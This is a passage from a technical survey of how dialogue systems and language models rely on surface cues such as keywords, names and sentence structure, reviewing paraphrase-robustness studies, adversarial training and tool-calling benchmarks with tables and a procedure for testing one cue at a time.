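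The study also measured how similar two texts are, which allows a fairer comparison. The score is 1 when the model's average word representations for the two texts point the same way. Negated messages and messages with phrases replaced from PPDB both had a similarity of 0.96 to the originals. The replies had a similarity of 0.69 after negation and 0.58 after the PPDB replacements (and 0.40 after generated paraphrases). So for changes of about the same size, VHRED's replies changed more when the meaning stayed the same than when it was reversed. They still changed somewhat after negation, so the model was not completely insensitive to it.

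### A model that used only the names

None of these changes had any effect on a second kind of system, DynoNet. Two copies of DynoNet each have a private list of entries, with details such as a school or company, and have to find the one entry on both lists. At each turn, a copy either writes a message or selects an entry, and the other can see the selection.

To find out what the bots were using, Niu and Bansal made much more drastic changes to the messages:

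| Messages between the bots | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94% | 16.1 |
| Every word random | 82% | 22.9 |
| Every word random except names | 95% | 17.2 |
| Names replaced with misleading ones | 77% | 24.1 |

The bots completed 82 percent of tasks even when their messages were meaningless, because they could learn from each other's selections and keep guessing. Putting back only the names restored their normal success rate, so the other words contributed almost nothing, except perhaps helping the bots finish about one turn sooner. Misleading names did more harm than random words, as one would expect if the bots relied on names.

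DynoNet belongs in the top right cell of the diagnosis table. It would have scored very well on a paraphrase test, because paraphrasers normally leave names unchanged. The airline bot had the opposite weakness, since it had trouble with unfamiliar verbs.

### Training against both failures

Niu and Bansal tried a different remedy for each failure. For changes that preserve the meaning, they kept training VHRED on the altered messages paired with the original replies. They used the usual loss, the negative log probability of the reply.

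This would be the wrong lesson for a negated message, because the original reply no longer fits. For meaning-changing edits they therefore added a second term:

L = −Σ log P(t | s) + α Σ max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

Here s is the original message, a is the altered one and t is the reply. The paper leaves out the first minus sign, but training has to raise the probability of t given s. The weight α is 1 and the margin M is 0.1. The second term penalises the model unless the reply is at least about 10.5 percent more probable after the original message than after the altered one. If the probabilities are 2.0 and 1.9 percent, the penalty is 0.1 + ln(1.9/2.0), or about 0.05. If they are 2.0 and 1.0 percent, there is no penalty.

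In a model that had finished ordinary training, the human reply was nearly always more probable after the original message, so the second term had little to correct. The researchers therefore used the model's own latest reply as t in that term.

The table gives VHRED's activity F1. Before the extra training, it scored 5.94 on unaltered messages.

| Extra training | Altered messages, before | Altered messages, after | Unaltered messages, after |
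|---|---|---|---|
| Generated paraphrases | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Antonyms | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

All three scores on altered messages moved in the intended direction, and training on all five meaning-preserving changes together raised the score on unaltered messages to 6.74. But a lower score after negation only shows that the model wrote something different. In its new reply to the negated GRUB message, the model said twice in one sentence that it didn't know how to do that. Crowd workers who compared replies to 100 unaltered conversations preferred the negation-trained model in 34 percent of cases and the original model in 41 percent.

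Working on only one of the failures can make the other worse. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then searched for synonym replacements that changed a correct prediction and antonym replacements that should have changed it but didn't.

| Training | Synonym search succeeded | Antonym search succeeded |
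|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With random synonym replacements | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| With synonym and antonym replacements | 25.7% | 34.3% |

A developer who ran only the synonym test would choose the second model, even though it misses changes in meaning most often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the correct answer, so the antonym figures are probably too high in absolute terms.

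### Sentence shape as a cue

A system can also depend on sentence structure. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, describe a sentence's structure as its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb for "Where is Paris located?" They tested whether fine-tuning could make a language model link a particular sequence to a subject area.

Their 21,606 training sentences each joined two names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. The pairs came from 17 kinds of fact, including countries, occupations and genres, and each kind had a single template with its own sentence structure. All the templates were deliberately vague. In the one for countries, the first name is only "generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second.

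The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, then gave it the first name in each pair and had it supply the second. They used five versions of each template. In a cross-domain test, the template came from another subject area, so a question about Paris and France might use the template for genres. The scores are the share of correct completions by the 13-billion-parameter model.

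| Version | Example for the country template | Own area | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with… | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to… | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with… | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under… | 0.13 | 0.24 |
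| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and… | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that sentence structure can override meaning. The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 is good evidence that the model's answer depended on the template. The corresponding falls for larger models were 0.51 at 1 billion parameters and 0.41 at 7 billion.

The evidence that the model relied on sentence shape and ignored meaning is weaker. The antonym example is a double negative. Something that lacks a superficial detachment from France is, if anything, connected with it, so "France" may still be correct.

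The model scored only 0.13 on the random-word version, which has the same sequence of parts of speech as the exact one, so that sequence alone was not enough for a high score. In the examples above, the synonym and antonym versions also keep "is", "to" and "a" in their places, whereas the random version keeps only "to". The model may have relied on these small words, or on a combination of words and sequence. The paraphrase has a different sequence but keeps "fundamental association", which might help to explain its score of 0.84.

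The paper opens with "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model still answered "France". Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was "complete nonsense". That is true of individual examples, but no fine-tuned model scored above 0.28 on random words.

The model also may not have learned anything wrong. A sentence saying that Paris is associated with something doesn't indicate whether to name a country or a river, and in the training data only the template showed which kind of answer was expected. The 7-billion-parameter model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province". The researchers counted this as an error because the expected answer was "Spain", but the template was used for facts about what kind of thing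 something is, and "province" fits the grammar better.

The experiment is still a useful warning for dialogue developers. If every cancellation request in the training data comes from one template and every tracking request from another, a model can learn to tell the templates apart without learning what either request means.

### The same test on released models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them, using instruction templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks. One task was to label the sentiment of a tweet, and another was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For these models, the researchers couldn't control which templates occurred with which subject. They treated a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it didn't. They then replaced words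 in the templates with synonyms:

| Model | Tweets, in-domain | Tweets, cross-domain | Inference, in-domain | Inference, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

These drops are harder to interpret than those in the fine-tuning experiment, because the definition of in-domain would produce a drop by itself. Suppose half the combinations of template and item are easy, with an 80 percent chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 40 percent chance. Among the combinations that a model gets right the first time, two thirds are easy, so it should get 67 percent of their synonym versions right. Among those it gets wrong, a quarter are easy, so it should get 50 percent of the synonym versions right. This 17-point gap would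 appear without any link between sentence shape and subject.

The samples also seem to have been small, since all four of Llama's in-domain scores on tweets, including those for other versions, are multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative because they could confirm training on these tasks only for OLMo.

### Memorised pairs and repaired questions

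A model might answer "France" to a strange question about Paris for two other reasons. It may have memorised that the two names go together, or it may treat the question as a mistake and answer what the person probably meant, as many people would if asked "Where is Paris undefined?"

Shaib and colleagues answer the first objection convincingly. If a model produced "France" whenever the input contained "Paris", it would score well on every version, whatever the template. The fine-tuned models did not, so memorised pairs can't fully explain their results. The researchers see signs of memorisation in Llama's nearly equal inference scores, but a model that had learned the task could also score about the same with both sets of templates.

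Their comparison between subject areas doesn't settle the second objection. An exact template from another area is a normal sentence that needs no repair, so a drop in score there doesn't show how a model treats odd questions. The low score on random words suggests that the fine-tuned model didn't repair complete nonsense, but it could still have repaired the antonym versions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini how a tweet's attitude would *not* be labelled, it replied that the attitude would likely be labelled positive. It may have overlooked "not" or treated it as a mistake.

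One way to separate these explanations is to let the system reject a question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) counts a model as reliable only if it answers reworded questions consistently and refuses or flags unanswerable questions. A fill-in-the-blank test gives the model little opportunity to reject one.

Testers can rule out memory more directly by writing new items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) did this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* for MNLI, a set of sentence pairs used to test whether a system can tell if the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence of an MNLI pair are a strong clue to a contradiction. The researchers produced 168 new pairs in this style and 148 that avoided the best-known clues, using source sentences published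 after 1 September 2026.

They then removed all the nouns and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. For example, guessing among three answers gives 33 percent, so a model that falls from 90 to 70 percent keeps 37 of 57 points, or 65 percent. The eight language models kept 50 to 75 percent on the MNLI-style pairs and 37 to 57 percent on the other pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, so that "not" and "never" were gone, the models kept less on the MNLI-style pairs (42 to 59 percent) than on the others (62 to 74 percent).

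The models can't have memorised these pairs, so the clues are a better explanation, although the two sets also differed in length. When nothing was missing, the models got 93 to 98 percent of the clue-free pairs right. They could therefore get most pairs right without the clues, but used them when other information was missing.

### Changing one cue at a time

Once a tester suspects a cue, the next step is to change it and keep everything else as constant as possible. A workable procedure is:

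1. **Baseline.** Choose requests that the system handles correctly, and run each several times to measure repeat agreement.
2. **Keyword.** Replace the suspected word while keeping the meaning, then keep the word while changing the meaning. A harmless edit in the same place provides a comparison. In *T-Lens* (2026), replacing the right tool in a request with an unsuitable one shifted a measure of whether the tool fits, taken from inside four language models, by 1.5 to 5.9 standard deviations. Renaming and rewording the right tool shifted it by at most 0.3.
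3. **Sentence shape.** Write each of two requests in each of two shapes, such as "Please cancel my order", "Could you cancel my order?", "Please track my order" and "Could you track my order?" If the output depends on the shape, it will differ between commands and questions. *CausalFlip* (2026) balances its questions in this way, with two phrasings for each of two opposite causal structures.
4. **Names.** Swap the name for another plausible one and check that the output changes accordingly. Invented names can cause failures of their own, as they did for the state trackers in *Know Thy Strengths*. Testers can also describe the thing without naming it, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) does with exam questions, or keep the names and scramble the rest, as with DynoNet.
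5. **Length.** Add a clause that makes no difference to the correct response. Li and colleagues added a relevant clause about a couch being too heavy to carry, and separately a clause of the same length about its fabric cover. Irrelevant clauses changed the models' results by at most 2.3 points, so the gains from relevant ones came from their content.

Testers should score each version against its own correct response. When Li and colleagues gave a judge model the requirement from the unedited scenario, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong.

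The table applies the procedure to the bag-of-words classifier described earlier, which gives "cancel" a weight of 6.

| Change | Message | Probability of cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Please cancel my order. | 97% |
| Keyword replaced | Please call off my order. | 8% |
| Keyword kept, meaning reversed | Please don't cancel my order. | 97% |
| Different sentence shape | My order: cancel it, please. | 97% |
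| Name added | Please cancel my kettle order. | 97% |
| Greater length | Please cancel my order, which I placed on my phone. | 97% |

Only replacing "cancel" has any effect, so the system relies on that word. Replacing a word is safer than deleting it, because broken sentences can push a model towards one answer. When the nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of the MNLI pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested, compared with 52 percent when the sentences were intact.

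A system may also respond to either of two cues. If a bot cancels an order when a message contains either "cancel" or an order number, removing only one of them from "Please cancel order 4417" changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Testers can find such pairs by removing both cues at once, as in "I don't want the kettle any more".

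## Paraphrase tests of language models and tool-calling assistants

Several studies from 2025 reworded the questions in well-known language model tests and found that accuracy usually fell, in most cases by less than 10 percentage points. Tests of assistants that call tools are closer to dialogue than these exam-style tests, but their results range from no drop to a drop of 17.5 points. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in how the testers treated names and scored the answers.

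### Rewording multiple-choice exams

The largest of these studies, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models six multiple-choice tests of science, reading, common sense and general knowledge. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, and the four answer options stayed the same. The models ranged from Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B down to very weak ones such as BLOOM-560m. On average, a model chose the same option for the original question and all five paraphrases 70 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the test.

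To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers assembled 1,000 versions of each test, picking one of the six wordings at random for each question. They counted a model as worse on paraphrases if its score on the original test was above the middle half of its scores on these versions. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models were worse on paraphrases, five were within the middle half and one was better. If the original wording were no easier than the others, only about a quarter of the models should have counted as worse. The drop is therefore very likely real, but it may be small, because scores on thousands of questions vary so little between versions that even a slight drop counts.

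The paper gives an average accuracy of 54 percent on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. The average on the original questions is 59 percent if each of the six tests counts equally and 55 percent if each question does. The 54 percent could be either kind of average, so the average drop was probably between 1 and 5 points.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, above 0.9 on all six tests. But the models' average scores ranged from 24 to 87 percent, and with scores so spread out, a drop of a few points rarely moves one model past another. A developer usually chooses between a few strong candidates, whose order could change more easily. The top five models here were within 4 points of each other, and rewording reversed a lead of 7.5 points in the comparison of the state trackers TripPy and SOLOIST.

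Consistency and accuracy were positively correlated among models with more than 15 billion parameters (0.79), but negatively correlated among smaller models (−0.51). The researchers found this hard to explain. One likely reason is that some of the weakest models ignored the questions. Falcon-7B, EuroLLM-1.7B and two BLOOM models have identical scores on all six tests, between 22 and 27 percent, which is what would happen if each of them always picked the same option number. Rewording a question wouldn't change such a model's answer, so the model would be consistent but inaccurate.

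The study's main weakness is that nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. The number of different answers from the models grew as wordings were added, and the researchers cite this as evidence that the paraphrases were good. But that number cannot fall when wordings are added, and it would also rise if some paraphrases had changed the question.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, ran a much smaller test of two 7-billion-parameter models, using school science questions from the easy and challenging parts of ARC. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, so neither could benefit from reading its own style.

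| Model answering | Questions | Original | Paraphrase | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 300 easy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 299 challenging | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 300 easy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 299 challenging | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The second drop is 0.07 because of rounding. The paper doesn't report gains and losses separately. A drop of 0.06 on 300 questions means 18 more losses than gains, which would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than about 75 answers had changed, so problems with the paraphrases and scoring are a bigger concern than chance. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added or omitted information, which the automatic checks had missed. Some errors also seemed to come from the strict answer format. However, when a paraphrase repeatedly failed the checks, the original question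 replaced it, which would have made the drop look smaller.

### Training on paraphrases

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) tried to make models less sensitive to rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased questions from four existing multiple-choice datasets, giving three wordings per question. Each model tested answered every wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time.

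The measure of consistency, XParaCon, starts from a model's accuracy on each wording of a question. Choi takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages it over all questions and converts the result:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

An increase of 1 in XParaCon means that the spread between wordings has halved. XParaCon doesn't measure whether the answers are right. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B had a higher XParaCon than Llama 3.1 8B, even though Mistral-7B was right 34 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B was right 74 percent of the time.

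RoParQ contains only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent. A question qualified if Llama answered it correctly in all eight option orders for one or two of its three wordings, but not for all three. About a third of the 31,610 candidates qualified. Because the questions were selected this way, the results can't show how often a model would be inconsistent on ordinary questions.

Choi then fine-tuned three small models to restate each question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that the correct option had not changed. The table shows XParaCon converted back into the average standard deviation, in percentage points, so lower is better.

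| Model | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
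| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The spread fell in five of the six cases, but Choi did not test the models on wordings from another source. The training and test questions came from the same four datasets, and the same two models paraphrased both sets. The airline bot that Guichard and colleagues trained on synonyms had also done very well on synonyms from the same generator, but it had gotten worse on ordinary requests.

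There are two other reasons to doubt the size of the gains. First, only the fine-tuned models received a prompt telling them to paraphrase the question before answering, so the prompt may account for some of the improvement. Second, Llama's large improvement is partly a result of how the test questions were selected. The test consists of questions that the original Llama happened to answer inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent, even if it now answered other questions inconsistently. The much smaller gains of the other two models fit this explanation.

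A tester could measure how much the training itself helped by testing both versions of each model with the same prompt on questions that people had reworded.

### What carries over to dialogue

All three studies test question answering and leave the answer options unchanged, so a model that misreads a paraphrase can still pick the most plausible of a few answers. A tool-calling shop assistant has no list of options to pick from. It has to decide whether to act at all, choose a tool and fill in the order number, and it may need to use what the customer wrote three messages earlier. Navarro Carranza warns that the ARC results may not apply to conversations with several turns.

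The size of the drops therefore shouldn't be used to predict how a dialogue system will do. The finding that a score on one fixed wording tends to be slightly too high probably applies to dialogue systems, since older tests of intent classifiers and state trackers found the same. The warning about consistency probably applies too, because an assistant can be perfectly consistent without being useful.

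### Rewording requests to tool-calling assistants

In a test of tool calling, the model receives a request and a list of tools, and has to produce the right call. For "What's the humidity in Miami this week?", this might be a call to a weather tool with two arguments, "Miami" as the location and 7 as the number of days. Arguments serve the same purpose as slot values.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, used Llama 3.1 70B to reword 200 requests from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, 2025), a widely used test of tool calling. One of the researchers read 50 of the paraphrases and found no change of meaning. In a separate test, the researchers kept the original requests and added about three related tools to the list supplied with each one. The table gives the percentage of correct calls.

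| Model | Original | Reworded request | Drop (points) | Extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 14.0 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 78.5 | 16.0 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 13.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 12.5 | 96.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 17.5 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 7.0 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 87.0 |
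| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 13.5 | 88.5 |

(A ninth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is missing because its published accuracies repeat GPT-4o mini's and don't match the percentage drops printed next to them.)

Most of these drops probably come from the scoring. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70 to 90 percent of the errors were mismatched argument values, and they attribute most of the failures to the scoring. For example, one original request mentioned "Miami,Florida", and the paraphrase changed this to "Miami,FL". Models entered "Miami, FL" as the location, but the scorer marked this as wrong because it accepted only answers such as "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

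Llama 3.1 70B got 7 of the 200 original requests and 35 of the paraphrases wrong. If 80 percent of those 35 errors were acceptable values missing from the scorer's list, only 7 real errors would remain, and the drop in accuracy would disappear. This is the most favourable assumption, because some of the mismatched values were presumably wrong. The researchers did not rescore the calls with a more flexible method, so the real drop is unknown.

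### Why another test found much smaller drops

*AgentRobustBench* tested 21 models, most of them small open ones, and reports that changes of wording and typing lowered every model's score by less than 5 points. That figure is an average over four kinds of change: typing errors, reworded requests, reworded tool descriptions and reworded argument descriptions. The last two hardly affected the models, which lowers the average drop.

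For reworded requests alone, 18 models lost accuracy, one stayed the same and two improved. The average drop was about 2 points. OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest drop, from 70.9 to 62.3 percent, although its average over the four kinds of change was just under 5 points. Typing errors lowered accuracy more, by nearly 8 points on average.

The two studies differ in almost every respect except size:

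| | Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor | *AgentRobustBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200, all from BFCL | 199 from five tests, including 32 from BFCL |
| Paraphraser | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 mini |
| Names in the paraphrases | Could change form | Had to stay the same |
| Scoring of argument values | Exact match with a list | Rules of each source test, some more lenient |
| Models | Eight in the table above, and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and o4-mini |
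| Accuracy on the originals | 90.5 to 97.5% | 51.8 to 77.9% |
| Effect of rewording the request | Drops of 7.0 to 17.5 points | From a gain of 1.0 to a drop of 8.5 points |

Names are the most likely reason for the difference. GPT-5 mini had to leave them unchanged, so its paraphrases could not produce a "Miami, FL" problem. The models in *AgentRobustBench* also gave fewer correct answers to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. The two studies had no model in common, so the difference does not show that the *AgentRobustBench* models were better at handling unfamiliar wording.

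Neither sample is large enough to measure a small drop. In *AgentRobustBench*, the 95 percent confidence interval for each drop extends about 9 points on either side, so even o4-mini's 8.5-point drop could be due to chance. However, these intervals seem to be calculated as if the originals and paraphrases were unrelated samples, and a paired comparison would probably be more precise. O4-mini got 17 fewer requests right after rewording, which would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than 66 results had changed between right and wrong.

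*AgentRobustBench* describes the earlier study as finding a loss of 13 to 19 percent from rewording and extra tools. The study's published table shows accuracy falling by 8 to 19 percent with rewording and by 1 to 8 percent with extra tools, relative to each model's original accuracy. Quoting one range for both makes extra tools look much more harmful than they were.

### Familiar words in the names of tools

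Misleading information about the tools caused the largest drops in *AgentRobustBench*, about 40 points on average. In these tests, the model has to choose between two tools that do the same job at different costs or speeds. In a typical failure, the model chose a tool whose name suggested it was cheap, even though its description listed a higher cost. This is also surface-pattern dependence, but the misleading words are in the tool list instead of the user's message.

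The 40-point difference should be interpreted with some caution. The tests of misleading information leave out one of the five sources, while the baseline includes it. The worst results came from tests in which the correct tool had an abbreviated name. In a published example, the user asks for a type of gene mutation and expresses no preference about cost or speed. Only "mut_type.find" counts as correct, although a user might be satisfied with the otherwise similar "mutation_type.find".

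Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, ran similar tests on 2,501 requests from a later version of BFCL and found that the weakness varies widely between models. When the user asked for the cheaper or faster option, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 63.7 to 24.2 percent, while the newer Qwen3.5-4B's fell only from 84.2 to 83.1 percent. When the user stated no preference, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell to 55.3 percent, though it is debatable whether choosing the more expensive tool is a mistake in that case. Typing errors and distracting extra tools together lowered each model's score by less than 4 points. Tajdini and colleagues did not reword the requests.

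Their explanation is the same as for the pictures of stars and moons. If the tools keep the same names throughout training, a model that chooses tools by their familiar names earns the same rewards as one that reads the descriptions.

The clearest example is AgentLM-7B, which had learned to use a simulated online shop through two actions, "search" and "click". When the researchers renamed these "find" and "press", a change people would hardly notice, the model's average score fell from 78.9 to 5.5.

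Tajdini and colleagues trained the model to treat equivalent actions alike. They replaced the action names with neutral labels, gave the same task a second set of labels, and penalised the model for assigning different probabilities to equivalent actions. After this training, it scored 76.0 with "find" and "press", although neither word had been a label in training. This is better evidence than RoParQ provides, because the test names did not come from the process that produced the training names. The model scored zero both before and after training when the two original names were swapped, so that "search" meant click and "click" meant search.

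### Three explanations of a drop

A model may do worse on paraphrases of a published test for three main reasons. It may have memorised the original questions. It may be sensitive to wording in general, including the sentence structures that Shaib and colleagues studied. Or it may have responded correctly in a form the scorer didn't accept, which Hua and colleagues think is common.

Testers can separate these explanations by adding a second set of items that matches the published set in style and difficulty but was written after the model's training ended. They reword both sets in the same way, have people check the paraphrases, and score every response twice, once requiring an exact match and once accepting any answer or action with the right effect. The table shows where each explanation, on its own, predicts a drop in scores.

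| Explanation | Published items, exact match | Published items, right effect | New items, exact match | New items, right effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised test items | Drop | Drop | No drop | No drop |
| Sensitivity to wording | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Rigid scoring | Drop | No drop | Drop | No drop |

A drop in accuracy will usually have more than one cause. Suppose accuracy on the published items falls by 14 points with exact matching but by only 5 when the scorer accepts any call with the right effect. Rigid scoring then accounts for about 9 of the 14 points. If accuracy on the new items falls by 3 points with the flexible scorer, sensitivity to wording accounts for about 3 of the remaining 5 points and memorisation for about 2. Detecting differences this small would take far more than 200 items.

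Testers must check the paraphrases first, because faulty ones would cause a drop in all four columns that looks exactly like sensitivity to wording. They should also count how many results changed, especially for the new items, where neither wording is familiar to the model and gains and losses may cancel out.

None of the three exam studies included new items, so they can't distinguish memorisation from sensitivity to wording. The study of 34 models used the tests' ages to look for indirect evidence of memorisation. More models did worse on paraphrases of older tests, as expected if the models had memorised the originals, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, with only six tests, not significant.

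The evidence on tool calling is a little clearer. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's error analysis suggests that rigid scoring was the main cause. *AgentRobustBench* avoided much of that problem by keeping names fixed, and the remaining average drop of 2 points is small enough that any of the three causes could explain it.

### Newer models and longer conversations

Most of the figures above come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they shouldn't be applied to current ones. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used 48 basic tasks and altered the user's request in four ways: making it indirect, leaving out details, adding distractions or adding contradictions.

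On average, the seven models got 97.9 percent of the unaltered tasks right, but only 77.3 percent after these changes. Individual models' averages on the changed tasks ranged from 70.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 80.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 90 percent of the failures began with the model choosing the wrong tool, whereas mismatched values were the main type of failure in the 2025 study.

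This drop does not measure the effect of paraphrasing, however. An indirect request can be a paraphrase, but a request with a missing or contradictory detail often calls for a clarifying question. The test accepted only one particular call, so a model that asked for clarification would have failed. The result shows that these models still had trouble with untidy requests, but not how they would handle a clear request in unfamiliar words.

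All of these tool-calling tests of reworded requests also use only a single request. Tajdini and colleagues tested conversations of several turns with a simulated user, but they changed the tools and the spelling, not the wording. In a real conversation, a customer whose request fails can try again in other words. This doesn't help if the system fails on that request however it is worded. But if the system gets 80 percent of the wordings of every request right, the customer will succeed within two independent attempts 96 percent of the time.

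The customer also has to notice the failure while it can still be corrected. A reply of "Sorry, I didn't understand" does little harm, but an order cancelled by mistake may be impossible to restore. The failed exchange then stays in the conversation, where it may help the assistant or mislead it further.

A tester can measure this by continuing the conversation after each harmless failure, with the customer either repeating the same words or using a second held-out paraphrase. The tester also sends that second paraphrase in a new conversation. If the second paraphrase succeeds more often than the repetition, rewording helped. If it succeeds more often in the new conversation than in the old one, the earlier failure reduced its chance of success.
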